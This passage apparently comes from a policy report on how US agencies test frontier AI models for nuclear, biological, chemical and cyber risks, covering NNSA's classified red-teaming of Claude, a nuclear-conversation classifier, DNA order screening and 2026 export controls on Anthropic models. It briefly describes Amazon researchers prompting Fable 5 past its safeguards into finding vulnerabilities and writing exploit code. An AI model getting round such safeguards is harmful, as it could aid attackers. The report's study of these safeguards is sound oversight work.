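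The Atomic Energy Act may also give DOE some power over developers. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), argues that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer if either suspected that its model was disclosing nuclear secrets. NIST's testing center has no comparable power. But a subpoena is more useful for investigating a suspected problem than for finding a new one.

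CITP also sees a high chance of liability when a model has only pieced the secret together from public sources. That seems too confident. CITP's main precedent is *United States v. Progressive*, a 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb. A judge temporarily blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no higher court ruled on the doctrine. The Act's main criminal provision on disclosure also requires an intent to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or reason to believe that the information will be used that way. A developer that didn't know that its model could produce the secret would have a decent defense, though a weaker one if NNSA had warned it.

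### How NNSA tests a model

The government can't share nuclear secrets with an AI company, so it has to test the company's model in a classified environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) describes the first such arrangement. Anthropic agreed to take part, used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare its Claude models for government use, and made one available in a top-secret computing environment. Anthropic believed this was a first for any frontier model. NNSA's experts then tried to get Claude 3 Sonnet to help with nuclear weapons. The pilot ran until February 2025 and later included a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

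Much of this testing came too late to affect a release, because Claude 3 Sonnet had been on the market since March 2024 and its successor since June. That is forgivable in a pilot meant partly to find out how to get a commercial model onto a secret network.

Biden's 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, would have made the process routine. The White House told DOE to seek to build automated tests that it could keep updating, an interface for experts to question models by hand, and "technical and legal tooling" for moving models into its facilities quickly. The legal tooling matters because a company handing over an unreleased model, its most valuable property, will want to know who can copy it and who pays if it leaks. With an agreement already written, NNSA could spend its 30 days testing the model instead of negotiating.

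DOE was due to complete its first evaluation under NSM-25 by April 22, 2025, and has not published a result. DOE also had to state in its yearly report to the president whether its testing methods were good enough. This requirement was sensible because outside scientists can't check a secret test for mistakes.

Anthropic didn't disclose the pilot's findings, so the public doesn't know whether either model gave NNSA's experts anything useful. Anthropic and NNSA's next steps suggest they thought the risk was at least worth monitoring.

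### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had built a classifier with NNSA and DOE's national laboratories. The classifier is software that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless ones, such as a student's question about reactors, and ones that might be part of an attempt to build a weapon.

The collaboration was difficult because NNSA couldn't tell Anthropic exactly which knowledge was dangerous, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. After a year of red-teaming, NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's staff, who turned it into a classifier. To test the classifier, Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, so nobody in government had to read real users' chats. Anthropic generated more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's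 *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labeled 96.2% correctly.

Those figures also imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. All of the errors were concerning prompts that the classifier missed, so 5.2% of the concerning prompts must equal 3.8% of all prompts. In a test of 300 prompts, that would mean about 220 concerning ones, of which the classifier missed 11, and only about 80 harmless ones.

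Eighty harmless conversations are a small sample for judging false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would have a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them (0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45). Almost everyone who talks to Claude about nuclear subjects is harmless. If 100,000 harmless conversations and 10 dangerous ones passed through such a classifier, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and perhaps 9 real ones. The 96% figure that Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) and others reported is also less informative than it looks, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right almost all of the time on real traffic.

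The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a percentage of Claude's real traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing current events. A second system, which summarizes groups of flagged conversations, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous-looking prompts from some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the results on artificial prompts, although Anthropic didn't say how many prompts the classifier caught or missed.

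A bigger limitation is that NNSA's guidance shaped both the classifier and its test. The test measures how well the classifier applies NNSA's list, but not whether the list covers everything a determined attacker would ask. NNSA also had to leave out whatever was too secret to share, which may include some of the most useful warning signs. The list is still much better than one written by people with no experience designing warheads.

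Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so that other developers could build something similar with NNSA. It didn't name any developers that had agreed to do so. An attacker can pick the chatbot with the weakest safeguards, so the classifier would be much more useful if every leading developer had one.

### What the 2026 dispute put at risk

On February 27, 2026, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a clash over AI safeguards, according to PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute was not about nuclear testing, but Salem (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that NNSA was one of the company's partners. Buntz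 (2026) reported in *Can your lab still use Claude?* that federally funded laboratories didn't know whether they could keep using Claude.

It isn't publicly known whether NNSA stopped testing Anthropic's models, or for how long. Testing a model for danger is different from using it for work, but both require NNSA to run the model on government computers, so a cautious lawyer might have told it to stop. Anthropic runs the classifier and could keep it running without NNSA, but it would become outdated if nobody updated the warning signs.

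The White House seems to have noticed the general problem. NSPM-11 lets agency heads issue waivers to keep testing arrangements with companies they would otherwise have to drop. They must personally report each waiver in writing to the president's science and national-security advisers within 30 days. That is a reasonable safeguard, though it may deter officials who would rather not defend an unpopular company. NIST's testing center said in May that it had renegotiated its existing agreements, including Anthropic's, so the February order hadn't ended all federal testing of Anthropic's models.

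The episode showed a weakness in testing that depends on goodwill. If a president falls out with a company over an unrelated issue, the government may stop checking the company's models even though they are no less dangerous.

### Computers, scientists and the Genesis Mission

DOE has far more scientific capacity than NIST's center. The Department of Energy (2025) testified in December 2025 that it ran the world's three most powerful publicly benchmarked supercomputers: Aurora at Argonne, Frontier at Oak Ridge, and El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore. Machines this large are useful for retraining a model to see how much more dangerous an attacker could make it, or for simulating whether an unfamiliar answer from a model would work. Asking a model questions does not require that much computing power.

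DOE's laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings, according to Horizon. Their scientists cover the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. Ten of the laboratories joined the TRAINS Taskforce when NIST's center set it up.

Some of DOE's AI testing concerns energy operations rather than weapons. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes a platform at Lawrence Livermore that tests AI models for weaknesses. It helps an electricity company judge whether a model is safe to rely on, but does little to show whether the model could help a terrorist.

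Most of DOE's effort on AI goes into promoting it. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 and DOE's under secretary for science, Darío Gil, runs, aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. It had 297 projects by the end of its first year (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). More than 15 agencies take part, with about $5 billion in research investments, GovCIO reported in August (*More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI Enabled Research*). Some of that money may have come at the expense of other science, though Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

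NIST joined on August 4, 2026, through an agreement with DOE's Office of Science, which is separate from NNSA. The agreement covers subjects including biotechnology, quantum science and new materials. NIST is contributing two two-year projects with the nonprofit MITRE. One aims to increase drone production capabilities tenfold, and the other is building AI agents that detect and fix cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids. The agreement brings the government's main AI tester together with its main nuclear laboratories, but NIST didn't mention testing frontier models in its announcement. Officials could add it, since NIST says the two sides are discussing further areas.

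### Promoting AI and judging it

DOE wants to work with AI companies on science, while NNSA judges whether their products are dangerous. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI were among the 24 organizations that signed Genesis agreements in December 2025, according to PYMNTS's *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science*. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that the mission had more than $800 million in commitments from its partners by July. Anthropic listed the nuclear classifier among its past projects with DOE when it described what it hoped to do under Genesis. An official who found a serious problem in one of these companies' models would cause trouble for a partner in the department's flagship program.

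DOE's history is a warning against having one agency both promote a technology and regulate its safety. The Atomic Energy Commission, one of DOE's predecessors, did both for nuclear power. Critics complained that promotion was corrupting regulation, and in 1974 Congress split up the commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety regulation, and most of the commission's other work eventually moved to DOE.

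Genesis and the testing of AI models for nuclear risks are at least run by different officials. Gil is responsible for science, NNSA has its own administrator, and only the Secretary of Energy is above both. But NNSA is also an enthusiastic user of AI. In June, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight vehicle it developed faster and more cheaply with help from AI under Genesis.

For nuclear weapons, this conflict of interest probably isn't very serious. Keeping bomb designs secret is one of NNSA's oldest duties, and an official who ignored a model that revealed them would risk their career to protect a research partnership. Genesis also loses very little if a company stops its model from discussing warheads. The conflict is more serious in biology, because the skills that make a model useful for designing a medicine may also make it dangerous. DOE's conflict would therefore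 get worse if it took on more of the biology testing.

DOE may also create some of the risk itself. FAS, a science-policy group, has published a warning that a model trained on classified data would give adversaries a single target to attack. A spy might only need to steal or query that model instead of stealing thousands of documents. However, CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes closer work between the laboratories and AI companies as a chance to strengthen defense research. Using these models every day should also make DOE better at testing them.

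### Whether DOE should test for more than nuclear risk

Officials in both parties have seen DOE as well suited to wider testing. In September 2023 David Turk, then its deputy secretary, told Congress that DOE could develop ways to assess and red-team AI models, according to Nextgov's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach* (2023). A year later the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) described the department's new role as leading nuclear and radiological tests and coordinating assessments of chemical, biological and other threats across the government. Under Trump, when the future of NIST's center was in doubt in mid-2025, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, named DOE, the defense department and the intelligence agencies as places that could evaluate CBRN risks. Horizon says some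 of the work could plausibly move to the national laboratories if NIST's center shrinks, but that the center's future is an open question.

The Energy Department's laboratories are an attractive choice for work on nuclear and radiological risks because they already have the scientists, the secure rooms and some experience. Any other agency would need years to acquire all three.

DOE has lacked a standing public mandate to test commercial models since NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25. The laboratories can continue voluntary tests, but managers tend to protect work that a president has told them to report on. Without such an order, testing competes for weapons scientists' time with warhead programs that do have deadlines.

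DOE also does not have an established way to work with every developer. Companies deal mainly with NIST's center, and DOE needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased commercial model. Its Genesis agreements give it contacts at most of the leading companies, but those contacts agreed to help with science and may be less willing to provide a model for weapons-related testing.

DOE could get around this by letting NIST's center deal with the companies and sending its own scientists to run the classified tests, much as NSM-25 intended. That would cost little and require no new law. A Senate proposal would go much further by creating a testing program inside DOE.

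## Who is responsible for chemical and biological risks?

No agency has been publicly assigned to decide whether a frontier model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) knows the most about dangerous diseases, but its only known role in testing models is through the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which has a seat on the TRAINS Taskforce. In April 2026 Congress broke up the Department of Homeland Security office that had studied the problem, and the published text of Trump's two June directives on AI does not name a lead agency. The government has done more to control the physical ingredients of a weapon. In November it tightened the rules on who may sell custom-made DNA to federally funded scientists.

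### Many experts, few assignments

HHS's strongest power is over dangerous pathogens and toxins. Its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Agriculture Department jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires laboratories to register before they can hold any pathogen or toxin on its list. The FBI checks the people who will have access. These rules cover samples and some genetic material but not instructions, so a developer whose model explained how to grow a listed pathogen wouldn't be breaking them.

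Another part of HHS, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, manages the national stockpile of drugs and vaccines and funds the development of new ones. It would want early warning of a dangerous model, because developing a vaccine takes much longer than releasing a model. NIH funds a large share of the country's biomedical research and can require its grant recipients to follow safety rules, but it can't use funding to impose rules on AI companies, which don't need its money.

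None of the main AI directives since 2023 publicly assigned HHS to test frontier models. NIST listed chemical and biological security among the TRAINS Taskforce's subjects when it named NIH, which is part of HHS, as a founding member, but it hasn't said what NIH has contributed. In AGORA's copy, the AI Action Plan's biosecurity section calls for CAISI, "national security agencies" and research institutions to keep evaluations up to date, and it doesn't mention HHS. This omission is strange because evaluators need people who can tell whether a model's advice would rescue a failing experiment, and NIH employs thousands of scientists who regularly deal with failing experiments.

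| Body | What it has | Known role in testing models, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HHS, apart from NIH | Control of listed pathogens and toxins; medical stockpile | None |
| NIH | Biomedical scientists; conditions on grants | Seat on TRAINS |
| DHS | Threat assessment and detection, now spread across the department | Seat on TRAINS |
| DOE laboratories | Chemists, biologists, classified facilities, supercomputers | Ten laboratories on TRAINS, but no standing order to test |
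| Defense Department | Chemical and biological defense programs | Seat on TRAINS |
| CAISI | AI evaluators; agreements with developers | Leads unclassified tests |
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Policy on biological research and DNA screening | None as a tester |

The Defense Department develops protective suits, detectors and treatments for soldiers, and some of its laboratories work with real chemical and biological agents. But the two Defense offices that NIST named as founding members of TRAINS, NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, specialize in computers. The department's chemical and biological experts may also take part, but nobody has said so publicly.

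CAISI is the closest thing to a lead agency, because the Commerce Department gave it the unclassified work and its mandate mentions both biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would have to rely on other agencies for most of the biological expertise.

### What happened to the DHS office

President Biden's 2023 executive order required DHS to study how AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office led the study, and DHS published the report in 2024. In it, DHS warned that weaknesses in US rules on biological and chemical security, combined with wider use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, whether deliberate or accidental. DHS also expected AI to help detect and respond to attacks.

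That office no longer exists. It had 249 employees in 2022, 200 in September 2025 and 137 by the end of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). A month later, on April 30, the DHS spending law for fiscal 2026 distributed its work among seven parts of the department:

- **The Secretary's office** got risk assessment and the National Biosurveillance Integration Center ($57 million).
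- **The Federal Emergency Management Agency** got training, operational support and programs that help cities prepare ($217 million).
- **The Science and Technology Directorate** got research and forensics ($54 million).
- **Customs and Border Protection, the Transportation Security Administration, the Coast Guard and the Secret Service** got detection equipment ($47 million).

These amounts total about $375 million, 8% less than the office's $409 million in 2025. Congress therefore moved most of the work instead of canceling it. The loss of almost a third of the staff in six months was a more serious cut than the drop in funding.

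Congress saw the danger of scattering the work. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, which explains the law, directs the Secretary to appoint one senior civil servant to coordinate the work across the department. The Secretary also had 90 days, until July 29, to tell Congress how DHS would avoid "degradation of the functions".

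Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, points out that an assistant secretary used to run the office and that a coordinator will have much less influence. Coyle wants Congress to rewrite the statute that created the office, but thinks some of the transfers make sense, such as giving border officers control of radiation detectors at the border. The office's head from 2023 to 2025 had argued in *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office* (The Hill) that the government should keep this "small but vital team" together.

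The former head has the better argument on AI, because judging a model takes chemists, biologists and intelligence analysts who talk to each other, and this is harder when they work for different bosses. A radiation detector, by contrast, works equally well whoever owns it.

For fiscal 2027, the administration has proposed moving most of the old office's functions again, including threat analysis, biosurveillance and research, this time to a new office inside CISA. CISA is an odd choice for extra work because it has lost about a third of its own staff, but it already works with AI companies and helps build the classified hacking benchmark. If the plan goes through, DHS's weapons experts would at least be in the same agency as its staff who work on frontier models.

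DHS is putting more effort into detecting attacks after they start. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* that biosurveillance is now one of the Science and Technology Directorate's top three priorities. The directorate already tests detectors in the New York subway, may add sites in Austin, Miami and Seattle, and launched a prize in September for AI methods that identify biological threats. Detection is useful whether or not the attacker used AI, but it can't help a developer decide whether to release a model. The directorate is also short of staff, with 402 employees in March 2026, down from 519 six months earlier.

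### How much models help with biological work

Two studies from 2026 give quite different answers, and both are probably right.

Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the laboratory trial whose transcripts Rodriguez and colleagues later reviewed, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. During the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks related to virus work in a real laboratory. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling these results, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore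 consistent with AI slightly hindering novices, making no difference or helping them a lot.

AI made a much clearer difference on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of written problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). Scores from experts without AI were available for four of the sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of them. About 90% of participants said that the models' safeguards gave them little trouble.

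Together, the studies suggest that 2025 models could supply much of the knowledge but little of the manual skill. This is somewhat reassuring, but the finding is becoming outdated because 2026 models do better on some of the points where bad advice held the novices back. Repeating the trial with current models would be much more useful than another benchmark, but the first trial took months, and developers now release new models every few weeks.

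Specialized models are a separate concern. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) cites Stanford research that used AI to design phages, viruses that infect bacteria. Phages may become useful medicines, and designing one takes expertise that a novice with a chatbot lacks. But a test built for chatbots would be of little use for assessing a model that writes genetic sequences.

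Officials disagree about how soon these risks will become urgent. Horizon reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, expects biology to have its own "Mythos moment" soon, but that many people are skeptical.

### How a supplier checks a DNA order

Someone who has learned from a model how to make a pathogen still needs the pathogen, or the DNA to build it, so the screening of DNA orders is the main safeguard outside the model itself. A careful supplier checks an order in this way:

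1. Software compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins.
2. If it finds a match, a trained employee checks whether the match matters, since harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones.
3. The supplier verifies who the customer is, and asks for a legitimate reason if the sequence is worrying.
4. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the supplier refuses the order and can alert the FBI.

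AI also makes screening harder. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign proteins of concern so that they looked unfamiliar but might still work. Some screening programs missed many of them. The researchers told the programs' makers before publishing, and the updated versions caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Somebody will have to keep testing and updating the programs as the design tools improve.

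### Who wrote the screening rules

HHS published the first federal guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA in 2010 and revised it in 2023, but both versions were voluntary for suppliers. OSTP then wrote the screening framework that Biden's AI order had called for. From April 26, 2025, the framework required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers who attested that they screened orders.

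Nine days later, on May 5, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. Public debate about it focused mostly on "gain-of-function" research, which can make a pathogen more dangerous. The order stopped federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in countries such as China and required agencies to suspend it in the United States until OSTP wrote a new policy. It also gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the DNA framework, make screening "verifiable" and add penalties. A researcher who broke the rules could lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

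The new national policy on DNA screening came out on November 5, 2026, fifteen months after the 90-day deadline of August 3, 2025. As 王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of coverage in the journal *Science*, federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from government-approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and screen their orders. The requirements phase in over 340 days, ending on October 11, 2027.

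Official approval is a real improvement on taking a supplier's word. Drew Endy of Stanford told *Science* much the same. The experts it interviewed also found several holes:

- The policy covers only researchers with federal money. A private company or a lone attacker can still use a supplier that doesn't screen.
- Suppliers need to check only sequences of at least 50 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA). Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that someone could order shorter pieces from several companies and join them.
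- It covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories. The government encourages manufacturers to buy these back and doesn't require it.
- It doesn't reach other ways of altering an organism's DNA, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out.

The first gap is the most worrying because officials fear AI will help a novice without a federal grant. Esvelt hopes suppliers will end up screening everyone, which is quite plausible for large companies because they would find it awkward to run two systems. The other three gaps matter less for novices than for experts, since joining short pieces or altering an existing organism takes skill. That could change if models become good at teaching those skills.

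王 also reports that the government assigned NIST to carry out the policy without giving it enough money. The agency had already lost hundreds of staff. NIST already has a program on *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, but deciding which companies may sell to every federally funded laboratory is much closer to regulation than anything its AI center does. Funding agencies such as NIH will presumably have to impose the penalties.

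A public list of approved suppliers would also show an attacker, by omission, which companies to try. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want the rules to leave bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Their pandemic-prevention group, Sentinel Bio, hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and that 90% will recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if 80% screened, an attacker who knew which suppliers did not could order from them.

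### What Congress could add

Only Congress can require every American supplier to screen. Members have introduced bills on this since at least 2023. That year's Securing Gene Synthesis Act would have put HHS in charge of the rules, but it never passed. After the November policy came out, NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argued that the executive branch had designed a workable system and that Congress could extend it using existing legislative text.

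Political conditions are unusually favorable for a law requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic nucleic acids. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds support in both parties and in the industry. Companies that already screen pay for it while their less careful competitors don't, and a law would remove that disadvantage. Hopkins also identifies obstacles, including gridlock in Congress and the risk that the industry will shape the rules to suit itself.

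American rules have limited force abroad, as Gronvall told *Science*. Hopkins is more optimistic and expects foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep selling to American customers. That should work for companies that want American universities' business, but it won't work for suppliers with no American customers.

### Chemical weapons have different gatekeepers

Chemicals have no equivalent of DNA screening. Many of the ingredients that worry officials are also used to make plastics, pesticides or medicines, and factories buy them by the ton. Controls therefore focus on particular chemicals and the places that hold them.

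The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency, also collects reports from American companies that make or use chemicals listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention. CISA ran a program that required high-risk chemical plants to protect their stocks and checked workers against the terrorist watch list, but Congress let the program's legal authority expire in July 2023. HHS would treat the victims of an attack, but its rules on listed toxins don't cover most industrial chemicals.

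An official could use Scale AI's DualChem benchmark to test whether a model has dangerous chemistry capabilities, but would need an expert from the Army's chemical laboratories or Lawrence Livermore to judge the results. As with biology, no published directive requires these laboratories to help.

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) sensibly divides the task of preventing an attack into four problems: general-purpose models, biological data, specialized biological tools, and DNA screening with laboratory rules. Agencies have legal powers mainly over DNA screening and laboratories, but an alarming test result would start with a general-purpose model.

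### What would happen if a developer reported a dangerous model

Suppose an American company is three weeks from launching a new model and has just run a trial with 40 people who have no biology training. Twelve of the 20 people who used the model solved a set of hard laboratory-planning problems, compared with 4 of the 20 who had only the internet. The company decides to tell the government.

No published federal directive requires an AI company to report chemical or biological risks from its models. President Biden's executive order would have required such a report, but President Trump rescinded the order. Companies can still contact the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is industry's main federal contact for AI testing.

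If CAISI found that a model posed a chemical or biological risk, it would probably tell the other members of TRAINS, including NIH. But since Trump replaced NSM-25 in June, this kind of sharing has depended mostly on habit and personal contacts. Nobody is required to tell the HHS officials who manage the medical stockpile.

Someone then has to check the result. CAISI's mandate covers unclassified biological tests, and in three weeks it could run benchmarks and try to get around the model's safeguards, but it could not repeat a laboratory trial that took Hong and colleagues a summer. DOE's laboratories could run classified tests with the developer's permission, but the order to develop such tests for chemical and biological risks ended when NSM-25 did. Executive Order 14409's early-access process would help only if the model were also highly capable at hacking.

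Suppose CAISI confirms that the model raises a novice's success rate from 20% to 60%. Whether that makes the model too dangerous to release depends on four questions. NIH or a DOE laboratory could answer whether planning was what had been stopping people. CAISI could answer whether models already on the market do as well and how reliably the safeguards hold. The intelligence agencies could answer whether any terrorist group is interested. No published rule assigns anyone to put these answers together.

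The White House, which also took up Mythos in April, would most likely make the decision. The developer can delay its own launch. BIS could restrict foreign access under export law, as Commerce did with a frontier model in June, but that would not address a threat from an American user. HHS, NIST and the research funders could monitor pathogens, DNA orders and medical supplies more closely if they were told about the threat.

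| Step | Who would do it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Report the trial to the government | The developer, if it chooses | Unassigned |
| Receive the report | CAISI | Assigned |
| Tell health, energy, homeland-security and intelligence officials | CAISI, partly through TRAINS | Customary |
| Run unclassified tests | CAISI | Assigned |
| Run classified tests | DOE laboratories, if asked | Unassigned |
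| Judge how serious the danger is | Experts in several agencies | Unassigned |
| Ask the developer to wait | Senior White House officials | Customary |
| Order a delay inside the United States | Nobody | Unassigned |
| Restrict foreign access | BIS | Assigned |
| Tighten control of pathogens and DNA orders | HHS, NIST and research funders | Assigned |

NSPM-11's classified annex might fill some of these gaps.

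The lack of assigned responsibilities might not matter much in a clear-cut case. If a model let amateurs make a deadly virus, the first official to hear about it would call the White House, and few companies would launch over the president's objection. The trial above is harder because it is ambiguous. It could reasonably happen that an official at CAISI thinks a DOE laboratory should investigate and the laboratory waits for a request. The company would then launch on schedule three weeks later.

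## How does the government review a model before release in practice?

In June 2026, the government restricted new models from two American developers. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export law to block foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both models down for everyone until July 1. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies because White House officials had asked it to limit the launch. The administration finished a voluntary framework for future reviews by August 1 but has refused to publish it, so these two cases are still the best public evidence of how a review works.

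### The June 12 letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

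Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability it had found. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, although he doesn't directly oversee AI testing.

On Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model in any country. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users.

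Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the letter at a House hearing in July. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of another part of Commerce, and named CAISI, NIST's testing center. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licenses, but they didn't review this letter, and Kessler said no such review was required. Commerce therefore made the decision without their formal sign-off, ten days after an order that gave the department only a consulting role in the new cyber tests.

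Anthropic's account makes the evidence look weak. The company found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. It also says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the office that Kessler named as the government's assessor thought highly of the safeguards, even though Anthropic had just lost two products because of them.

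But the company is reporting a government opinion that favors it, and outsiders can't check it. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the June order. CAISI may also have formed its view only after June 12, with evidence that Lutnick didn't have when he signed the letter.

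A prompt, short pause to find out how far the trick went would have been easy to defend. A trick that gets a model to do something mild may also work for something much worse, and Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at hacking than all but the most skilled people. The letter's inclusion of Mythos 5 is harder to justify. Its users already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable's safeguards gave them very little. Including Mythos 5 also took a defensive tool away from the organizations Anthropic had chosen to receive it.

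### How an export control stopped a domestic release

Export law can apply to sharing technology within the United States, as well as to shipping goods abroad. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Canadian colleague, the law can treat this as an export to Canada, which officials call a "deemed export".

Commerce usually announces export controls by publishing a rule, but it can also send one company an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies the company that it needs a license for particular transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers. The letter to Anthropic applied to all foreigners worldwide.

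The control reached American users in four steps:

1. Commerce treated the two models as items subject to export law.
2. It treated using a model over the internet as receiving the item, although users never get a copy of the weights.
3. It required a license for access by any foreign national, including those inside the United States.
4. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, so it cut off both.

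The letter didn't prohibit Americans from using the models, so only the last step affected them, and that was a practical problem. A developer that had already verified its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans. If developers expect more such letters, some will probably start checking citizenship, and export controls will then become a weaker way to stop a domestic release. Export controls would also do little about a model whose weights were already public.

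The letter cited two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations let BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

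Mayer Brown doubts that these powers cover what Commerce did. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Commerce didn't identify that item in its letter. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June. The rules on military intelligence apply to particular countries, so they are an odd basis for restricting a user in Canada or Britain.

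The firm also cites the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress that would let BIS regulate remote access, as a sign that BIS lacks the power now. That is weaker evidence, because members of Congress sometimes write bills to settle doubt about a power an agency may already have. BIS's own published advice is a bigger problem for the government.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the letter exceeded Commerce's authority. Commerce withdrew the controls within three weeks of imposing them, so a court has much less reason to rule on them. The government can therefore still threaten to use the same power against another developer, even though its legality is uncertain.

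### What ended the restriction

Lutnick loosened the controls on June 26 with a second letter that let certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. Fable 5, the public product, stayed offline.

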